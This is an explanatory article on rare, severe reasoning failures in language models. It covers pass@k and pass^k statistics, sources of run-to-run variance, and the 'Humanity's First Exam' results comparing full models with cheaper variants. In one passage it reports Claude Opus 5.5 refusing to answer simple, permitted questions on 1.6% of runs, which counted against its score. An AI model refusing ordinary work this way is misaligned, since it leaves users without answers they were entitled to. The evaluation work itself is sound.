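# Rare severe reasoning failures in language models with high typical scores, and how they differ between full and smaller model variants

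## What an average score leaves out

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing a likely continuation each time. Developers and outside testers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a method for marking the answers. A model can answer the same item differently on each attempt, or run, so careful testers run every item several times and report the mean or median result. Most published comparisons report little besides this typical score.

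A model with a typical score of 95% fails on one run in twenty. A reader cannot tell from the percentage alone whether those failures fall at random across the test or always on the same few items, or whether any of them would do real damage. The small share of runs with the worst results is called the tail. It matters to buyers because developers commonly sell a cheaper or faster variant of their full model, under a name such as mini, nano, flash, lite or haiku. The smaller variant's typical score can be only a few points lower, but it is harder to determine whether its tail is also only a little worse.

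### Two models that both average 95%

Suppose two imaginary models take a test of 100 questions. Model A has a 95% chance of getting each question right on every attempt. Model B always solves the same 95 questions and never solves the other five. If the test is run once, both models will score about 95.

Model A has run-to-run variance, meaning its results differ when it repeats the same item under the same settings. Model B has no run-to-run variance but does have systematic failures, which are items or kinds of item that a model gets wrong on nearly every run.

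Testers separate the two with a small family of measures. The chance that a single run is correct is pass@1, which they estimate by averaging over all the runs they have. The chance that at least one of k runs on an item is correct is pass@k, and the chance that all k are correct is pass^k. If a model has a chance p of solving an item, and its runs are independent of one another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

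pass^k = p^k

and the figure for a whole test is the average over its items. Here are the two models over eight runs of the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 95% | 95% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 95% |
| pass^8 | about 66% | 95% |
| Wrong answers in all 800 runs | about 40 | 40 |
| Questions missed at least once | about 34 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the total score | about 2.2 points | 0 |

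Both models make about forty mistakes, but Model A's are spread across a third of the test and Model B's are all on the same five questions. B looks more dependable when measured by pass^8 or by the steadiness of its total score. However, it is useless to a user whose work falls among those five questions, even if they ask repeatedly. Asking A three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy from 95% to about 99.3%. A tester can find B's bad questions with two passes through the test and warn users about them, but can't do the same for A because its mistakes aren't tied to particular questions.

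The example also shows why an average score is not enough to calculate pass^k. Raising 0.95 to the eighth power gives the right answer for A but is almost thirty points off for B. Measuring pass^k requires running each item several times and recording the results separately for each one. Few published figures are calculated this way. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, generally uses pass@1 even when it runs every question three or five times, though it reports pass^5 for one test of agents that analyse data.

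### When zero variance is bad news

Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Over many runs of one item the mean is p. The mean of the squares is also p, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, and the variance is the second figure minus the square of the first:

variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It is 0.0475 at p = 0.95, and zero when the model is always wrong (p = 0) or always right (p = 1).

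A's total varies by 2.2 points, which is the square root of 0.0475 added up over a hundred questions. A model with a 70% chance on every question would vary by 4.6 points, and one with a 50% chance by 5. So a smaller variant that drops from 95% to 70% will vary about twice as much from run to run simply because its accuracy is lower. A variant so weak that it scores zero will look perfectly consistent. Any claim that small models are "less predictable" needs checking against this formula first.

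The formula also explains why A and B can look identical. For a single run of a randomly drawn question, the variance of the result is 0.0475 for both models. This variance is always the sum of the average of p(1 − p) within items and the variance of p between items. All of A's variance is within items, and all of B's is between them. A tester who runs each item once can measure only the total. A tester who runs each item twice can tell the models apart, because A will miss an average of only 0.25 questions per test both times, while B will miss five.

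In practice, a model's score can vary widely between runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open reasoning models twenty times each on school mathematics competitions and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in pass@1. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than three points. The upper end of the reported range is a little hard to believe as stated. With 30 questions and independent runs, the variance formula p(1 − p)/30 limits the standard deviation to 9.1 points, so either something raised or lowered scores across whole runs, or the 15 is closer to the difference between the lowest and highest runs. Either way, their advice to average at least ten runs on tests this small still holds.

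### How much harm a failure does

Right-or-wrong scoring gives the same zero to an error in the third decimal place and to a drug dose ten times too high. A severe failure is a wrong result with large consequences, as measured on a scale that the testers set before the test. Setting the scale first matters because someone who has already read the wrong answers can nearly always find one that looks appalling.

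Counting only severe failures can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model fails on 5% of runs and 1% of those failures are severe, while another fails on 2% of runs and 10% of those failures are severe. The second model has the better typical score but four times as many severe failures, one in 500 runs against one in 2,000. When graders mark answers on a scale, they can measure the low end directly with worst-at-k (the expected lowest score among k answers to the same item) or CVaR (conditional value at risk, the average score over a fixed share of runs with the lowest scores).

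### How developers make smaller variants

Developers vary in how much they disclose about how they make smaller models. The simplest method is to train a network with fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, because every parameter uses memory and arithmetic each time the model writes a word. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Chinese company DeepSeek discloses that it distilled its reasoning model R1. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the smallest distilled version began as an existing mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained further on worked examples.

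A provider can also keep all of a model's parameters but store each one in fewer bits, which rounds them more coarsely and makes the model faster and cheaper to run. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested a dozen model configurations on research-level physics, including an eight-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, can matter more than the choice of model. In the same physics test, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort wrote about 24,700 tokens (short pieces of text) of hidden reasoning per run, at a cost of 27 cents, and solved 5.7% of the full problems. At minimal effort it wrote no hidden reasoning, cost about 2 cents per run and solved none of them.

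Public descriptions of closed models often give little beyond the model's purpose. Zhu and colleagues describe OpenAI's o4-mini as a smaller, faster and cheaper relative of o3, and describe Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly, but give no parameter counts or training recipe for either. The cheaper models also do not necessarily use less reasoning. Flash used slightly more reasoning tokens per run than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o4-mini used nearly as many as o3. When a mini model fails on a problem that the full version solves, an outsider can rarely tell whether the cause is size, training, precision or reasoning effort.

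### Why answers change even at temperature zero

At each step, a model computes a score for every token it might write next. The temperature setting controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but commercial services often return different ones.

The problem starts with rounding, because computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order of addition can therefore change the result. In ordinary double precision, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0, because −10^20 + 1 is rounded to −10^20. A model's token scores are computed from very long sums, and the order in which a chip adds the terms depends on how the software divides the work.

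A provider processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the batch size changes with traffic. A different batch size can lead the software to split up the sums behind the token scores differently, which changes the scores very slightly. This usually doesn't affect the output. But when two tokens are almost tied, as happens many times in a long chain of reasoning, the change can reverse their order. The model then writes a different word and continues from there.

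Hardware can also change scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8% for one model and 6% for another. Their standard temperature was 0.8, so these differences combine hardware effects with random sampling and do not show how much hardware matters at temperature zero.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to prevent rare severe failures. It tends to turn run-to-run variance into systematic failure, so a model that solves an item four times in ten under random sampling may get it wrong every time at zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower temperatures gave steadier but lower scores. Many tests of reasoning models use a temperature above zero. Artificial Analysis sets it to 0.6 for these models unless the developer recommends another value.

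### A short history, 2024 to 2026

Much of the early evidence for odd failures in strong models came from a family riddle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, describe experiments with this "Alice in Wonderland" problem, which they first made public in May 2024. They wrote four versions that differ only in N and M, and ran each at least 30 times for every model and style of prompt.

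GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, averaged 48%, but it was correct on almost none of its runs with one version's small numbers and on almost all of them with another's. This difference could not be inferred from the average alone. It is Model B's pattern on a single riddle, with little variance within each of those two versions and a great deal between them. When the researchers kept the same families but asked a different question, such as the total number of girls or of Alice's siblings, the models did well, so the failures did not come from trouble with reading numbers or basic family relations. On the low-scoring versions, the most common answer was wrong, so majority voting would not fix the problem.

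Nezhurina and colleagues compared models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with their scores on an easier, reworded problem about friends. DeepSeek's full R1 scored 97% on MATH-500 and 59% on the friends problem, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 0.3%. Other distilled versions did better on the friends problem, with 54% for one with 70 billion parameters and 11% for one with only 7 billion. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged above 70% across the reworded problems and fluctuated only weakly. Distillation can therefore leave a severe weakness that a model's MATH-500 score doesn't reveal, but a model won't necessarily have one because it is small or labelled "mini".

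These results call for caution because the problems closely resemble one another, as the researchers acknowledge, and because public riddles end up in training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the riddle, solved the original nearly every time, but its performance collapsed on an unpublished version that mentions both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the riddle itself, and they support this by reproducing the pattern in a small Llama model trained on examples of the original.

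LLMastery's *OpenAI o1-mini Revisited*, a less formal test from November 2024, compared o1-mini, a small reasoning model, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by running one task 200 times on each. The models rated from 0 to 10 how well a technical article would suit a technical expert and a non-technical manager. The score was the expert's rating minus the manager's, which is usually 5 or 6 when people do the rating. o1-mini had the best mean, 4.84 against 3.88 for GPT-4o, but also the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 1.12 against 0.49. About a tenth of its runs scored below GPT-4o's usual level, and it produced a negative score, which means it rated the article as a better fit for the manager. LLMastery judged that some of these failures were of a kind usually found only in smaller models.

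This evidence is thin because it comes from one article, and the score measures agreement with human habit more than correctness. The test also left out the full o1, so it lacks the most useful comparison, between that model and o1-mini. It did include both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the mini had a lower mean (2.42) and a wider spread (0.84). Still, the test gave early numerical evidence for the main worry, because o1-mini had the best average and was also the model most likely to surprise its user.

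For CritPt, a 2025 benchmark, more than fifty physicists wrote 71 unpublished problems of the kind a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Zhu and colleagues ran each model five times on the 70 problems whose answers they kept private. They reported average accuracy and a stricter rate, which counts a problem as solved only if at least four of the five runs are correct. GPT-5 at high effort averaged 5.7% but scored 4.3% on the stricter rate. With code and web search, it averaged 12.6% and scored 10.0%. Every other reasoning model fell to zero on the stricter rate, and the ordinary chat models already averaged zero.

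The counts behind the percentages suggest a smaller loss of reliability than the sharp one Zhu and colleagues infer. GPT-5 without tools got about 20 of 350 runs right (70 problems, five runs each). Three problems passed the strict rule, and they must account for 12 to 15 of those 20 correct runs, so most of its successes were repeatable. o4-mini had about two correct runs in total and Claude Opus 4 had one, so neither could have got four right on the same problem. Their zeros reflect how little they could solve and don't measure how consistently they solved it.

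The smaller steps into which the physicists divided each problem give a fairer comparison. When models worked through these steps using their own earlier answers, the strict four-in-five rule lowered o3's score from 7.4% to 3.7% and o4-mini's from 5.6% to 2.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 8.1% to 4.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4.1% to 2.1%. Each model kept about half its score, so the smaller models solved fewer steps but seem to have solved them about as repeatably as the larger ones did. This evidence is limited, because the strict scores rest on only four to eight steps per model and, as Zhu and colleagues warn, five runs are few. A step that a model solves 80% of the time would fail the four-in-five rule about a quarter of the time by chance.

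GPT-5 at high effort failed systematically on one step of a published problem about detecting errors in a quantum computer. It solved the first two steps in all five runs and the third in none, so its run-to-run variance was zero on each step. With a tool for running code, it solved all three steps every time.

Scores on CritPt have since risen a long way, partly because the test has been corrected. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the original version, with 35.7%. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked 56 of the problems, repaired the faulty ones where they could and worked out the answers again. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a reported 32.3% on the original 70 problems, averaged 87.5% over four runs on the 54 they kept. These two figures cover different sets of questions, but the model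 scored 82.6% on the 56 even before any wording was repaired, so most of the gap came from the marking.

CritPt now has a second version, and the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October uses its 40 hardest problems. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on those problems and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Scores elsewhere are already near the maximum. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a result of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, working with tools, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. That is one miss in fifty, and the percentage doesn't show whether the model would fail the same problem again.

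When every attempt at a question is marked wrong, the fault may lie in the question or the marking rather than the model. On four of the six physics benchmarks they audited, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, which is how Model B's five bad questions would appear. The model was at fault in 12 of 250 such cases. In the rest, the question or its official answer was defective, or the marking software had rejected a correct answer, for instance because it was written in a different but equivalent form. Nobody reviewed answers marked right, so the audit could only raise the scores. Even so, a tester without expert review would have reported about twenty times too many of these failures.

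Some real failures remained after the corrections. John Sous, who co-wrote the audit, writes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that these models are capable of "astonishing feats of reason, but also of equally shocking mistakes". GPT-5.6 Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts on 45 of the 462 questions in the six corrected tests. One of these questions required it to find three whole numbers, 48, 16 and 128, and add them. In all four attempts, it found the correct numbers but added their reciprocals instead.

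## Elementary questions asked many times: Humanity's First Exam

Anyone can see that a model has miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture, without the physics needed to see that GPT-5.6 Sol added up the wrong three numbers. On 24 November 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a benchmark made up entirely of questions as simple as the one about the mugs. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, an older test of expert knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports how 18 models did when answering 544 such questions six times each, without search or code execution.

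### How the researchers chose the questions

The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one seed prompt and three variants that test the same skill with a different picture, wording or set of names. In one family about coloured lettering, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. One variant shows a neon sign and asks for the third letter of each word, and another shows a whiteboard and asks for the second consonant. Finding the second consonant takes slightly more work than finding the second letter, so some of the differences within a family will be differences in difficulty.

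Pictures accompany 316 of the prompts, and Google's Gemini models generated most of those pictures. The other 228 are text only, with tasks such as reversing a string, sorting a list or following an awkward formatting rule. Google published 112 prompts and kept 432 private so that models can't learn the answers, as one model apparently did with the Alice riddle.

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models then on the market got it wrong at least once in four runs. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that ordinary people could relate to it and that a failure would look absurd. Each variant then had to draw a wrong answer from at least one of seven models. Because of this selection, the error rates don't represent everyday use. Converting them into everyday rates would require knowing how many candidates the models answered perfectly, which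 the paper doesn't report.

The filter is looser than it sounds, though, because five models with four runs each give a prompt 20 chances to produce an error. If every model had a 97% chance of answering correctly on each run, a prompt would still pass the filter 46% of the time. So the test probably mixes prompts that expose a real blind spot with prompts on which one model was unlucky once. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the authors had finished collecting prompts, so the authors did not write the questions around those models' failures. The evaluated models may still have influenced the final set somewhat, because the authors used these models' answers when auditing the prompts and cutting each family from five prompts to four. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is offering $50,000 of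 merchandise for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so future versions will also select for model failures.

To check that the questions were easy for people, Kelly and colleagues gave each seed to four people who had not written or reviewed it. They worked with pen and paper or a plain notepad, without calculators or copy and paste. Across 315 candidate seeds, they were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every family if fewer than three of the four people had solved its seed, along with 115 more families in which an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong answers or other faults. On the remaining 136 seeds, human accuracy was 90.8%, and the visual ones typically took about a minute.

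The 90.8% human accuracy is slightly inflated because the researchers computed it from the same answers they had used to select the seeds, keeping only those with a score of at least 75%. Still, 12 of the 18 models beat the human figure on single runs. All four people were right on only 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%. "Elementary" means that a question needs no special knowledge, not that people always answer it correctly. The researchers didn't ask any one person to answer the same family repeatedly, so the models' consistency scores can't be compared with a human score.

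### Scoring sixteen runs at once

The benchmark uses pass@4 and pass^4, the chances that at least one run in four is correct and that all four are. With six runs recorded, there are 15 ways to pick four of them. If c of the six runs were correct, then

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / 15

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four runs from the c correct ones. The score for pass@4 uses the same 15 picks and counts those with at least one correct run.

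| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/15 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 14/15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With six runs per prompt, one miss cuts a prompt's pass^4 score from 1 to 1/3, and two misses cut it to 1/15. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a prompt correctly, so that its true pass^4 is 0.815. All six runs will be correct 73.5% of the time, giving a score of 1, and exactly one will miss 23.2% of the time, giving 1/3. No possible score is close to 0.815. But the scores average out at 0.815, so pass^4 can be reliable for a whole test despite being nearly useless for a single prompt.

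The family scores combine the four prompts:

family pass@4 = 1 − the product of (1 − pass@4) over the four prompts

family pass^4 = the product of pass^4 over the four prompts

Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 runs, four on each prompt, is correct. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are correct. A single miss in the family's 24 recorded runs lowers its family pass^4 to 1/3, one miss on each of two prompts lowers it to 1/9, and three misses on the same prompt lower it to zero. One miss in an otherwise perfect family lowers family pass^4 for the whole test by about half a percentage point. Kelly and colleagues calculate 95% confidence intervals by resampling whole families, and the intervals for family pass^4 extend 4 to 8 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

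Family pass@4 is not much use for comparing models. A model gets credit for a family even if it solves one prompt and fails the other three every time, and the lowest score of any model at its main setting was 98.5%. Kelly and colleagues subtract family pass^4 from family pass@4 and call the result the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Because family pass@4 is always close to 100%, the gap adds almost no information to family pass^4.

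### What the strongest models still miss

The top five models were GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. They were right on 96% to 98% of single runs. Their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

The fall is smaller than independent errors would produce. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks if the errors compound. If every run had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The five models did much better because their errors cluster on particular prompts.

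Kelly and colleagues estimate that, averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from systematic failures, meaning prompts a model got wrong on all six runs. The other half comes from prompts it got right on only some runs. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is far from this average. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, which leaves almost no room for run-to-run variance. It failed 73 of its 3,264 runs, and the only split of those failures that fits the published percentages has 11 prompts wrong on all six runs. Those 11 prompts account for 66 of the 73 failures, which makes GPT-6.2 Astra very similar to Model B from the earlier example.

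This makes one of the paper's conclusions hard to accept as worded. Kelly and colleagues argue that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of capability, and they cite family pass@4 scores of 99.3% to 100%. But GPT-6.2 Astra got its 11 prompts wrong in all six runs, so no run shows that it could have answered them. It usually solved closely related prompts, so it doesn't lack the skill in general, but "inconsistent" is a misleading word for its failures on these 11.

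The failures are also surprisingly narrow. Each of the top 12 models failed only one prompt in 61% to 85% of the families where it had any failure, and it solved the other three on every run. Testing a model on one version of a question therefore reveals little about how it will do on the others, whether it passes or fails.

Different companies' models often fail on the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of its 108 runs were wrong. The other three prompts had 11 wrong runs in total. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model had failed on a random prompt. Checking an answer with another company's model therefore catches fewer of these errors than it would if the models failed independently.

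### Full models beside their cheaper relatives

GPT-6 offers the widest contrast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page calls Astra the company's most capable model and lists its price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives GPT-6 Luna's prices as $0.10 and $0.50, a hundredth of Astra's. OpenAI says only that it trained the cheaper models with similar methods, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Rolls Out Cheaper GPT-6 Sol & Luna Models*.

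Anthropic sells Claude Haiku 5.5 below Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, with Claude Fable 5.2 above all three. Carbon is the flagship of the Gemini 4 models in the test, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presents Neon as a cheaper way to get frontier-level results. Google's models are harder to compare because Flash and Flash-Lite come from the earlier Gemini 3 generation, so any comparison between them and Carbon mixes the effects of size and age. The table shows each model at the highest reasoning effort that Kelly and colleagues tested.

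| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
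| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 96.4% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 95.6% | 88.4% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 90.9% | 75.8% | 44.7% |
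| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Luna failed about a quarter of its runs, roughly eight times as many as GPT-6 Astra. Even with four tries and a perfect way of picking out a correct answer, Luna would solve only 85.4% of the prompts, while Astra solved 96.8% on the first try. Luna also generated about four times as many hidden reasoning tokens per run. If OpenAI bills that reasoning as output, Luna's runs cost a twenty-fifth as much as Astra's on this test, rather than a hundredth.

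Haiku's disadvantage is much smaller than Luna's. It failed about 16% of runs, nearly twice the rate of Opus 5.5 and two and a half times that of Fable 5.2. A buyer who knew only that both were their makers' cheap models could not have predicted this difference.

The order breaks in two places. Neon beat Carbon by 5.3 points on family pass^4, though the confidence intervals overlap heavily. They tied at 97.5% on the mathematical and rule-following families, and Neon's lead came mostly from picture and spatial questions. Neon also reasoned for longer, using about 9,900 tokens per run compared with Carbon's 6,600.

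Sonnet 5.5 beat Opus 5.5 by 4.6 points. Kelly and colleagues attribute this largely to refusals, because Opus declined to answer on 1.6% of runs and Sonnet on 0.3%. Their figures support a smaller role for refusals. If every refusal, cut-off answer and software error counts as correct, Opus rises to 67.4% and Sonnet to 70.0%, so Sonnet keeps more than half of its lead. Both scores have a margin of error of almost 8 points, so the lead may well be due to chance. A refusal is also a milder failure than a wrong answer, because the user can see at once that something has gone wrong. Opus gave wrong answers slightly less often than Sonnet, on 7.1% of runs against 7.4%.

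The results for older models suggest that the cheapest models have improved least. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 28.6% on family pass^4 and its successor GPT-6 Luna scored 25.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 18.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 18.6%. OpenAI's mid-priced model improved from 54.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 86.9% with GPT-6.2 Sol. Franzen reports that GPT-6 Luna improved on its predecessor in benchmarks while costing half as much or less, so OpenAI may have used most of the progress to lower the price. Google's ordinary Flash models improved from 31.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

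### Is Luna less consistent than its average implies?

Luna's average is so much lower than Astra's that its pass^4 was bound to be lower too. Comparing Luna's pass^4 with its pass@1 raised to the fourth power, the value pass^4 would take if the model had the same chance of success on every prompt, can show whether Luna is also erratic for a model of its accuracy. The following figures are calculated from the published table and do not appear in the paper.

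| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 96.8% | 74.8% |
| pass@1 to the fourth power | 87.8% | 31.3% |
| Measured pass^4 | 94.9% | 60.9% |

Luna's measured pass^4 is almost twice what it would be if its errors were spread evenly across prompts. Luna therefore reliably solves some prompts and reliably fails others, rather than having a one-in-four chance of failing each one.

However, this comparison can't show that any model is too erratic. The average of a set of fourth powers is never lower than the fourth power of the average, so apart from sampling noise, pass^4 can't fall below the figure in the second row. Its upper limit is pass@1, which it reaches when a model always solves or always fails each prompt. Astra's score lies 79% of the way from the lower limit to the upper one, and Luna's lies 68% of the way, so Luna's results are slightly more scattered by this measure.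 The difference is weak evidence, because the scale isn't fully independent of accuracy and the margins on Luna's scores are 4 or 5 points.

Comparing models with similar averages is a fairer test. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 83.6% on single runs, but Haiku, the smaller variant, had the higher pass^4 (76.3% against 73.1%). By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower average than Luna (71.3%) yet a slightly higher pass^4 (62.0%). Humanity's First Exam selected its prompts using a set of models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8, which may have distorted their results. The two pairs point in opposite directions, and neither difference exceeds the margins of error. This benchmark gives no good reason to think that small models are less consistent than other models with the same accuracy.

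Luna is still not dependable. Dividing pass^4 by pass@1 gives the chance that a model that has answered a prompt correctly once will also answer it correctly on the next three runs. That chance is 98% for Astra and 81% for Luna. A developer who puts a prompt into a product after one correct answer from Luna therefore has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing a failure in the next three runs.

### What extra reasoning fixes

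Kelly and colleagues ran all 18 models again at low reasoning effort. For most of them, more reasoning raised family pass^4, sometimes by a lot. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3% to 67.6%, Claude Haiku 5.5 from 10.9% to 41.6% and GPT-6 Luna from 8.4% to 25.6%. ReasonBench, which repeated each test thirty times, provides evidence against the value of extra effort.

The effect of extra reasoning is clearest in GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pass@4 was 97.9% at both low effort and the highest setting tested, while its pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. The extra reasoning removed nearly all of its run-to-run variance but left its systematic failures roughly unchanged. In smaller models, it reduced both. Luna's pass@4 rose from 79.0% to 85.4%, so it began to solve some prompts it had previously almost always failed.

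The benefit of higher reasoning effort depends heavily on the kind of question. For Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort raised family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 28.5 points for questions that impose strict rules on the answer and 1.9 points for counting objects. More reasoning lets a model check its steps, but it apparently helps little when the model has misread the picture.

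Much of the gain from reasoning comes from the first small amount. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. A few models gained nothing from the highest setting. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at the highest setting, where it wrote more than twelve times as many reasoning tokens.

Some of this variation arises because companies define "low" effort differently. Neon wrote 787 reasoning tokens per run at low effort and Carbon wrote 29, so comparing them at the same label puts Neon 24 points ahead instead of 5. The top settings also differ. Kelly and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra at xhigh, although OpenAI lists a higher setting, max. Effort can also matter more than the choice of model. Haiku at its highest setting beat Sonnet at low effort, 41.6% to 35.3%, but Luna at its highest setting scored far below GPT-6 Astra at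 low effort, which scored 80.9%.

### What kinds of mistake the models made

The 18 models failed 5,823 of 58,752 runs. Of these failures, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% were runs that hit the length limit. The refusals all came from Anthropic's models, and the length limit mostly affected Haiku 5.5, which sometimes reasoned for so long that it never gave an answer.

Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the wrong answers by cause. It read one failed response for each combination of prompt and model, and they assumed that the model's other failures on that prompt had the same cause. About 73% were errors in reading a picture. The two most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and chose the same cause in 84% of cases, so the broad division is probably sound, although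 no human annotators checked it systematically.

So many of the errors were visual that the headline scores are a less reliable guide to text-only work than the scores on the text-only families. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on those families and 64% to 89% on the families with pictures.

People and models found the categories difficult in opposite orders. Across all the candidate seeds, people did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). In the final set, the models scored 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical and rule-following ones. Even within the final set, seeds that all four people solved were no easier for the models than seeds that one person had missed. A user's sense of what is easy is therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail.

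Fable 5.2 attributed 132 of the 1,492 failed combinations to slips in carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 of those came from the small models (Luna, Haiku and the three Flash and Flash-Lite models). In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. The paper doesn't report how many of the 42 came from small models, but at least 21 must have, because all the other models together had only 21 slips. This is the clearest sign in the benchmark that smaller variants can fail in a different way as well as more often. Software could catch these mismatches by comparing the final answer with the working, wherever the developer can see the working.

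Luna was much weaker than Astra on text as well as pictures. On the mathematical and rule-following tasks, none of which is harder than primary-school work, Luna's family pass^4 was 30.0%, compared with 92.5% for Astra and 70.3% for Haiku. Luna scored higher than Haiku on reasoning and language, 52.2% to 37.8%, but that category has only 18 families, so the margins of error are very wide.

In 8% of wrong runs, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's collapse on the altered Alice riddle looks like an earlier case of the same error.

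The marking is a possible source of error, as it was in the physics benchmarks. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded every answer. Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that about 3% of them, or some 170 runs, might be correct or defensible. A faulty official answer to one prompt could affect up to 108 runs across the 18 models, so the flagged runs could include at most a couple of badly broken prompts. Even a couple would matter for GPT-6.2 Astra, which always fails just 11 prompts. The published audit did not cover answers marked right, so some wrong answers may have been counted as successes. If the grader favoured Google's models, the bias would affect comparisons between companies far more than comparisons between a company's own full and smaller models.

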